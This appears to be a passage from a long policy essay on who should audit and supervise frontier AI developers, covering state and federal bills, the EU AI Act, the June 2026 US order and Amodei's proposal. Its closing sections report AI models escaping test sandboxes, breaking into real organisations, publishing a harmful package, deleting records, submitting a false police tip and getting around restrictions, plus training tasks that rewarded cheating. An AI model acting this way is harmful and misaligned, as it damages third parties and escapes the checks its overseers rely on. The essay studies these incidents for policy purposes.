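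The engrossed Illinois text has a different weakness. It lets a developer redact its audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and gives the attorney general access only to the redacted report. The attorney general might therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing relevant passages. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could ask for a verifier's full report and the evidence behind it.

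Congress might override Illinois's law before the first audit takes place. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a federal bill that would stop states from imposing new obligations on transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic AI risks, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies oppose giving up strong state laws for weaker federal standards. On audits, at least, the federal bill looks stronger than Illinois's law for the biggest companies. It is weaker for developers that earn over $500 million a year but have spent less than $1 billion on AI, because only Illinois would require them to be audited.

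### The argument from pay and numbers

The best argument for private auditors is that they can hire people who know how to do the work. A specialist who can find a gap in a sandbox can earn a great deal at a frontier developer. A private auditor can compete for that person, add staff when a client trains a new model, and charge the client for the cost. A government agency has to work within pay scales and wait for its budget.

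Suppose that checking one developer properly takes 30 specialists, and that ten developers need checking. A public agency that did all the work itself would have to recruit 300 people. If four private firms employed those specialists, and the agency assigned ten officials to oversee each firm, the agency would need only 40. These figures are invented, but the agency will need far fewer people whenever overseeing an auditor takes much less work than auditing.

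That is probably true, though the gap may be smaller than it looks. An agency can check paperwork cheaply, but to find out whether an audit was any good, it has to repeat some of the work. Repeating a tenth of it in this example would take another 30 people about as skilled as the auditors, so even a small regulator would need a few dozen expensive experts.

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act seem to recognise this. Their draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, add fees from developers and verifiers, and let CAISI pay technical staff up to the vice president's salary. It would also remove the 15-appointment limit on a special hiring power at CAISI's parent institute. These measures would narrow the pay gap but not close it. They also slightly weaken the case for private auditors, because Congress could use the same methods to staff a supervisor.

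An agency that oversees only a few auditors may find it hard to revoke a licence. If one of the four firms turned out to be careless, the agency ought to revoke its licence, but the firm's clients would then need a new auditor at once, and the other three might have no spare staff, so officials might well give the careless firm another chance. The threat of revocation is credible only if the remaining firms have enough spare capacity to take on those clients.

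The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) offers another reason to rely on outside auditors. It argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so their neutral technical oversight will erode. A private auditor might hold to an unwelcome finding when an official under political pressure could not. But private auditors would still be exposed to that pressure, because under the proposals in Congress, officials decide which auditors keep their licences. An administration that wanted lenient audits could approve lenient auditors.

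### A profession that barely exists

Illinois's law "describes a profession that does not exist", according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026). The wording of the engrossed bill supports this. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for financial statements but not for the safety of frontier models. They must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The FRONTIER Act borrows most of this language for its compliance audit but calls for generally accepted "approaches" rather than "standards", perhaps because its drafters noticed the problem.

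The complaint goes slightly too far, because many of the skills exist. Contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study and test AI models, and from UL Solutions, an established product-testing company. But hardly any organisation has examined whole frontier developers, with deep access and against a recognised standard, often enough for anyone to know whether its conclusions are reliable.

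Illinois also does not need thousands of auditors. Very few companies have both trained a frontier model and earned over $500 million in a year, and they have until 1 January 2028 to hire an auditor. Poor audits are a more likely problem than late or missing ones. A large accounting firm could bring in a few engineers, check that the published framework matches the company's records, and produce a competent-looking report that missed the faulty sandbox.

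More auditors would not help if they had nothing to examine. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. If nobody wrote down why a manager dismissed an alarm, an auditor asking eight months later will have to rely on people's memories, which may be incomplete or self-serving.

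### Making more auditors

The simplest remedy for a shortage of verifiers is to delay the requirement until one is available. The FRONTIER Act would give very large developers a year to retain a licensed verifier, starting when the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. Its predecessor, the discussion draft, set the deadline at one year after enactment, whether or not a verifier was available. The newer rule would not require developers to hire a verifier when none is available, but if nobody qualifies, the obligation never begins. Congress would at least find out, because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed verifiers.

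The bill also lets a verifier subcontract specialised work while staying responsible for the result. A firm that specialises in governance could hire another to attack the sandboxes, which is a sensible way to use scarce experts.

Protection from lawsuits is a more doubtful remedy. Under the bill, a licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its own wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would want to sign an opinion that might expose them to a billion-dollar claim, and insurers might refuse to cover those that did. But fear of ruin helps keep auditors careful. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. Brundage and colleagues also want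 legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, but only if the auditors follow established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability. The bill's immunity is harder to reconcile with the second condition.

A verifier could lose its licence for carelessness if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It would have a defence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This defence is fair to good verifiers, but it also gives every verifier a reason to recommend many repairs.

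Some states have started by addressing who may audit AI. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for California's measures, describes three such bills. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state should license AI auditors. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to bring people together to write standards for auditors, and its AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. However, California's SB 53 does not require audits. Illinois does require them but has not settled who is qualified to perform them.

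Brundage and colleagues would accredit auditors in tiers, with endorsements for specialities, so that a firm good at testing models would not also have to claim expertise in judging boards. They would also build demand through government purchasing and insurance, which could support new firms before any law required their services. They want someone other than the developers to fund, or at least help fund, research on audit quality and to publish the results. This proposal is modest and probably among the most useful, because customers who can't tell a good audit from a bad one will tend to buy the cheaper one.

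The Federation of American Scientists proposes the most complete remedy, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. A new firm could then get work without persuading a developer to choose it, and the pooled fees would give it some income to help it grow. Developers also could not shop around for a friendly auditor. Whether that is enough to make auditors independent depends on the evidence about who pays them.

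The weakness is that paying the fees would be voluntary. The companies most worried about what an auditor might find would have the most reason to stay out, leaving the careful ones to pay. Combining the clearinghouse with a legal duty to undergo audits would solve this, since developers would then have to use an accredited auditor.

None of these remedies can quickly produce experienced people. Many of those who understand frontier models best work for frontier developers, and rules meant to keep auditors independent would exclude some of these experts. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between the industry and auditing, and the FRONTIER Act would require applicants to prove their independence from the industry to get a licence. Strict rules would leave the first auditors short of expertise, but loose ones would fill the new firms with recent colleagues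 of the people they audit. A government agency would face the same choice, because it would have to recruit from the same small group, usually at lower pay.

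## The case for direct government supervision

A developer may leave its sandboxes unsafe even after a licensed auditor reports the problem. Supporters of direct supervision want public officials to examine frontier developers continuously and to have the power to order repairs. They argue that a developer does not bear most of the risk and may lose business if it is more careful than its rivals. They can hold this view while accepting that the developer's engineers understand the models better than officials do.

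### Outsiders and rivals

In the sandbox case, the firm whose server the model entered had no say in the test. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, treat harm to people in that position as a reason for governments to intervene, including through audits.

Competition adds to the problem. Suppose two equally matched developers are each deciding whether to spend two extra months on safety checks. The checks are worth $1 billion to a developer that does them, because it avoids some accidents. But if only one developer does them, $3 billion of business moves to the rival that launches first. With these invented figures, a developer's gain in billions of dollars is:

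| | Rival does the checks | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does the checks | 1 | −2 |
| Developer skips them | 3 | 0 |

The developer is $2 billion better off skipping the checks, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip them and gain nothing, although they would be better off if both did them. A voluntary pact helps only if the reputational damage from breaking it would exceed $2 billion for a company. A regulator can impose a penalty of that size, or refuse to let an unchecked model launch.

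Competition can also reward care, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If recruits and customers made the checks worth more than $3 billion to each developer, both would do them without a regulator. But this is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about that race but criticises him on much else.

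### Powers that auditors and directors lack

The law can give officials a right to evidence, while an auditor without that right depends on the company's goodwill. In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. Nobody outside OpenAI could require it to provide the rest of the access he had promised.

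Governments also have secret intelligence. A spy agency may know which electricity companies foreign hackers are studying and which software flaws they exploit. It can't publish this in a safety standard, but it can use it to design tests and warn likely victims. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model's apparent ability to find software vulnerabilities (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Anthropic could have warned the same banks itself, but probably with less effect.

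A supervisor that sees every developer's records can notice that three developers use the same faulty network settings and tell them all to change the settings that day. It can also stop a test when a developer's directors would rather continue.

A public body has these advantages only if a law grants them and the body has staff able to use them. The European Union has written many of them into law, the United States has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement, and Amodei has proposed going further than either.

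### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a sequence of steps that the Commission's AI Office can take, and the sandbox case shows how those steps might work.

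Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents, such as the safety plan for hacking tests and the report on the escape. A company that refuses can be fined for the refusal alone, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Article 93 lets the Office require the company to reduce a serious risk, and in an extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

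The Office can open a formal dialogue with the company before it demands access or a remedy. If the company offers to rebuild its sandboxes, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. The company would then be accountable for the repair to a public authority as well as to its own board.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Christoph estimates the maximum for Alphabet at more than €9 billion, far more than the penalties in Illinois. Even so, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay at most $1.5 billion. In the example of the two rivals, it would still be better off skipping the checks and paying the fine. The power to keep a model off the market is a stronger deterrent, because the developer would lose the business it hoped to win by launching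 first.

The power to restrict or recall a model is the strongest remedy European officials have, but it is less useful against an accident during development. It takes effect only when a company wants to sell the model in Europe, and a model that escapes from a sandbox in California may not be on sale anywhere. Officials can still ask questions before the launch, because a company must tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will count among the most advanced, and must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.

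In the year before it could enforce the rules, the AI Office relied on cooperation. It received information from developers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Most of the relevant companies signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet their duties. The Commission said it would trust signatories more and send more information requests to companies that did not sign. When Christoph wrote in May, Meta was the most prominent of these.

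The Commission opened a formal investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with its Grok tool. It did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the AI Act's powers work.

The Digital Services Act offers a guide to how long enforcement may take. Its main duties for large platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of those cases led to a fine in the first year. If the AI Act follows the same pattern, the absence of a fine before the second half of 2027 would mean little. The AI Office may well be slower, because it is, in Christoph's view, badly under-resourced.

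### The American order of June 2026

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that encourages developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump refused to sign a version on 21 May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

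The order gives agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, then decides which models are advanced enough for the scheme to cover. Companies may decline to take part, and the order forbids federal agencies from requiring a licence or advance approval for AI products. The White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

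The scheme could still do some good. If the classified tests showed that a model could take over a common type of controller in power stations, officials could warn the power companies, help them install a fix and ask the developer to wait. Most developers would probably agree, since few would want to explain a blackout that the government had warned them about. But a developer could still launch on day 31, and officials would have no power under the order to stop it.

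The administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable from public access, so the order's voluntary language is slightly misleading about what Washington can do. A company that declines a request today might later face a much cruder measure, without ever having had a published test it could pass.

A review just before release also comes too late for some accidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to the paper, the incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to place its own evaluators inside companies, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. The hypothetical sandbox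 escape would also be over before a 30-day review began.

The administration has kept its framework for carrying out the order confidential. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups asked Trump to publish it. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They accepted that parts might need to stay secret, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure published. Without these, smaller developers can't prepare for a review, and Congress can't tell whether the arrangement works well enough to write into law.

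### Amodei's November proposal

Anthropic's position developed over several months. According to Quartz (2026), in June it asked Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay a dangerous release. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and cited bank supervision as a precedent.

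Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on bank supervision, told CNBC that Amodei's proposed evaluators differ fundamentally from bank examiners, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Government examiners work on the premises of a large bank and can tell it to end a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers. In extreme cases they can close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill added that if a company could choose its evaluators, limit what they saw and ignore their conclusions, they would look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

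The November plan goes some way towards meeting this objection. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts:

- A company would assess the risks every time a frontier model started training or internal use, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed private testers would examine models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
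- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- A company could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Under these rules, the developer in the sandbox case would have had to assess the model's hacking ability before using it internally. An on-site evaluator could have read the alarm log on the day of the escape, and the testing body could have halted further training until someone repaired the network. Neither the EU's market powers nor the June order allows such direct intervention at that point.

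Amodei calls the plan an early outline, and some of the design is still unclear. The testers hold the power to block training, so Hill's criticism would still apply to the embedded evaluators unless they could call on the testers to act. If a private firm is licensed to halt a rival's multibillion-dollar training run, the law will also have to specify who can overrule that firm, and how fast.

Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. He wants U.S. states to remain free to go beyond federal law in most areas, and would let victims sue a company even if it had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) supports both proposals in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees that liability is necessary but not sufficient.

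Anthropic also set itself a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It postponed its next large training run from November to January at the earliest. Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Anthropic accepts 14 days now but wants the law to require 60 to 90. Amodei notes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If its rivals carried on, a company with a three-month lead would lose about a sixth of it by waiting 14 days and all of it by waiting 90. Anthropic is therefore behaving like the developer in the table, which would take more care if everyone else had to. A less charitable reader could conclude that Anthropic wants the government to impose on others a burden it will not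 yet accept itself.

The proposal's chances improved with the midterm elections. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, though the White House may be unreceptive (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### When officials should do the auditing

Even a government with strong powers must decide which checks its own staff should do. Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, most of them American, from aircraft certification to medical software. They divided each audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public officials are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials assess only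 the auditors.

From these cases they drew a logic with three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. Criticality rises when the information is sensitive, when checking a company's claims is expensive, when the risk is uncertain and when third parties could suffer serious harm. The higher it is, the stronger the case for a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Find out who has the necessary staff, money, expertise and access, or could acquire them. When criticality is low, this matters more, and a private firm may be the efficient choice.
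3. Assign each part of the audit to a suitable auditor. Officials might develop a test, for example, and a private firm might run it.

One example is the risk that a model could break into the computers that run an electricity grid. Information about this risk is very sensitive, because a good test would use flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and the results would show an attacker which of them the model can exploit. A blackout would also mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the developer.

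Checking AI systems is expensive, and the risk is uncertain. Albert Ziegler leads a team at the security company XBOW that tests unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. According to 凤凰网, he said that testing a model from outside can show whether it can do a dangerous task. But to judge the whole system, a tester may need its instructions, tools, permissions and activity logs. Even then, a serious danger might appear only under a combination of conditions that the testers never tried.

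All four factors therefore favour public officials. The second step complicates this, because the best people are spread across government and industry. Intelligence agencies know the attackers and hold the classified material, while companies such as XBOW employ people who test models every day. It would make sense for officials to write the secret tests, run the most dangerous ones themselves and judge the results, and to hire a private firm for the rest. Another private auditor could check who approves sandboxes and what happens when an alarm goes off, since such audits are routine in other industries.

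Stein and colleagues recommend something similar for AI in general. They want public bodies to participate directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could do most governance and security audits, as well as tests that only compare inputs with outputs.

They also found more public involvement in industries with a few large companies. Frontier AI fits that description. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five developers and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private profession built from scratch.

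The study does not show that these arrangements work. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how effective the audits were, and nine cases are too few to separate one cause from another. Officials may do so much in aviation because their work prevents crashes, or because crashes make the news and voters expect a government response. The three steps are best read as a careful summary of what governments have chosen to do, and they are useful guidance if those governments mostly chose well.

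### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has been the most prominent critic of Amodei's approach. In September, Sacks argued that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, similarly argues that Anthropic needs AI to keep its "effective oligopoly".

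Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have done so. But the table of two rivals shows why voluntary delays are likely to be short when a company can't make its competitors stop too.

The worry that supervision would favour large firms is better founded, and Hill shares it, but thresholds reduce the problem. Anthropic's June framework covered only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, so an ordinary start-up would not be supervised. A company approaching those thresholds would still have to plan for the cost of supervision.

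Developers that publish their models' weights might suffer most, because a supervisor can't recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, and might therefore block its release. Sacks had made a related complaint in July, during a dispute over whether to treat Chinese open models as the product of stolen technology, when he said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). A good law would require the supervisor to justify any such refusal by the danger of the particular model.

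Distrust of Anthropic is also an odd reason to prefer the accord, because the accord lets Anthropic and five other large companies agree on safety standards among themselves. Karpf shares that distrust and concludes that society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. If Karpf is right, someone other than the companies has to set the pace.

Capture can also happen slowly, as supervisors come to adopt the company's point of view. Hill acknowledged that bank supervisors failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accused them afterwards of being too close to the banks. Officials who work inside an AI developer every day, and might hope for a job there, would face the same temptation. Rotating officials between companies and publishing the orders they issue would help. A private evaluator whom the company selects has at least as much reason to be friendly to it.

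### Delay, leaks and political abuse

Legislation is slow, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Such delays are a reason to create a supervisor early, because an official who can already demand documents and halt a test does not need a new law for each new danger.

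Reviews also delay a model's benefits. If a model would bring $100 billion of benefits a year, a 30-day review would cost about $8 billion. The review would be worth that if it cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $10 billion, but not if it cut the chance by only half a point. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they suggest that supervisors should spend their time on the few models that could cause a catastrophe and leave the rest alone.

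Adding inspectors also increases the number of people who could leak a model's weights or a list of unrepaired flaws. Officials can reduce that risk by working on the company's premises and taking no copies. Companies have security weaknesses too, and Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Stein and colleagues treat sensitive information as a reason to use public auditors, but an agency that handled secrets carelessly would weaken that argument.

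Political abuse is harder to guard against. Juan Londono, the Cato Institute analyst who later welcomed the accord, approved of the June order's voluntary approach but objected to how much discretion it gave the NSA's director. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. An agency that could halt training could do such companies even more harm. Congress could require written thresholds, published reasons and a very quick appeal to a court, since a company with a three-month lead would gain little from winning its case after six months.

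## Do internal controls catch problems and get them fixed?

Supervisors and outside auditors would learn much of what they know from a developer's own alarms, records and staff, so even the strictest regime depends partly on internal controls, and self-regulation depends on them almost entirely. In 2026 the public could see unusually clearly how well these controls work, because developers disclosed a series of tests in which their models acted on real outside systems. Google and Meta reported such incidents, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *The New York Times*. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough detail to show which controls failed.

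A developer may lack a control it needs or have one that misses the problem, or its leaders may not act on a warning. Better engineering can add a missing control or improve a weak one, but more warnings will not help if leaders ignore the ones they already get.

### Break-ins during hacking tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which versions of its model Claude had broken into real organisations.

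In these tests, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a made-up network built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open, and neither noticed until July. One version of Claude got into a real company's database. Another published a harmful software package to a public library, and the package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the library removed it. A third broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

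Anthropic moved quickly once it looked. It halted its hacking tests on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents themselves.

In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic explained in September that the search had relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven test runs, so fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts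 recorded a known break-in. People could not have read that many transcripts, so the quality of the search depended on how well the AI reviewed them.

The network settings failed as a control, but the larger fault was having so few other safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". The company had no process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed, and for most tests it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs that led to break-ins each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so with a live alarm there would have been plenty of time to stop them.

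A company can work hard on its controls and still miss a problem that nobody thought to look for. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But that effort overlooked tests, especially those in other firms' environments.

### A diagnosis that changed

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. By September it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence and changed its mind. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

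Some of the reassuring details also became less convincing. The model that stopped by itself may have done so by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns. The model that entered the database had also deleted records, which the July account did not mention.

A company's prompt first report is a poor basis for deciding that a problem is solved. Directors who read the July account might reasonably have paid for better network checks and left the models' training alone. Anthropic attributes the early mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly, though it was probably right to warn the victims before it understood everything.

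A separate case supports the later diagnosis. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a badly configured network cannot explain those actions.

### The false police tip

The best-documented delay involves a much less dangerous act. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other reports allow a fairly complete timeline:

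- On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.
- On 23 July, Anthropic began its search for break-ins. The search covered hacking tests, and this was not one.
- More than two months after the tip, Anthropic discovered it, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*.
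- On 7 October, Anthropic told the police, who found the tip in the site's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.
- On 9 October, Anthropic published an account.

The police therefore waited 81 days to be told, and they complained that nobody had told them for months, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the problem. If discovery took at least two months, the company notified the police less than three weeks later. A rule requiring disclosure within, say, 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only the time between discovery and notification.

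There seems to have been no control to stop the model from submitting the form. A Korean summary of Anthropic's findings, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports the company's view that clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures.

The harm was small because the police site filtered out the tip. The public software library's own security system had likewise removed the harmful package. In both cases, outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test limited the damage with their own controls. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone could tell them it was false.

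Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms or got around restrictions. Some involved government websites, and the company briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged the real-world impact minimal. It also cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate. This fix is blunt but sensible, because the company had just learned how long its models' mistakes can go unnoticed. The drawback is that the evaluations become less realistic, and a model may behave differently on an imitation of the internet.

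### OpenAI's ignored warning

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. *The New York Times*, which saw the messages, published the story on 29 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the story's opening.

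OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, according to 杨. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, make most day-to-day security decisions.

The reported reply gave the release date as the reason to carry on, and did not dispute that monitoring was inadequate. This is what one would expect if competition was shaping the decision. Better monitoring might not have stopped these models, which escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. It is also easy to be too harsh in hindsight, because executives at a large developer presumably receive many warnings and newspapers tend to hear about the ones that come true.

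The warning also reached the right people, so another reporting channel that ended with the same executives would have changed nothing. Employees had complained before, in a June 2024 open letter about the dangers of advanced AI from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers*). In October 2026, three former OpenAI employees alleged that the company had fired them on pretexts and had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, but whichever side is right, it may deter other employees from reporting gaps in monitoring.

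Warnings can also fail because reviewers misjudge them, even when no one is putting a launch date first. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its staff could check them. Automated monitors flagged tasks that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to the models' later recklessness. It froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of those in use.

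| Case | What failed | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's break-ins disclosed in July | Network settings, with little behind them | Anthropic, up to about three months later, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's January break-in | Network settings, and then the July search | Anthropic, about seven months later, while preparing for an outside review |
| False police tip | Apparently no control on sending the form | Anthropic, more than two months later |
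| Anthropic's flawed training tasks | Reviewers dismissed valid flags | Automated monitors, before the reviewers overruled them |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in | Executives left a reported gap in monitoring; the sandbox then failed | Two employees warned about the gap months beforehand |

### Whether the repairs hold

OpenAI has had to make its repairs more than once. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that on 18 August the company paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. In its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI promised more secure research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company will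 readily accept that overhead after a public embarrassment, but it may be less willing to after a year without incidents.

About a month later, a research model gained limited internet access despite the August repairs. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The repairs had probably failed, and the company had probably also become much better at noticing problems and stopping work.

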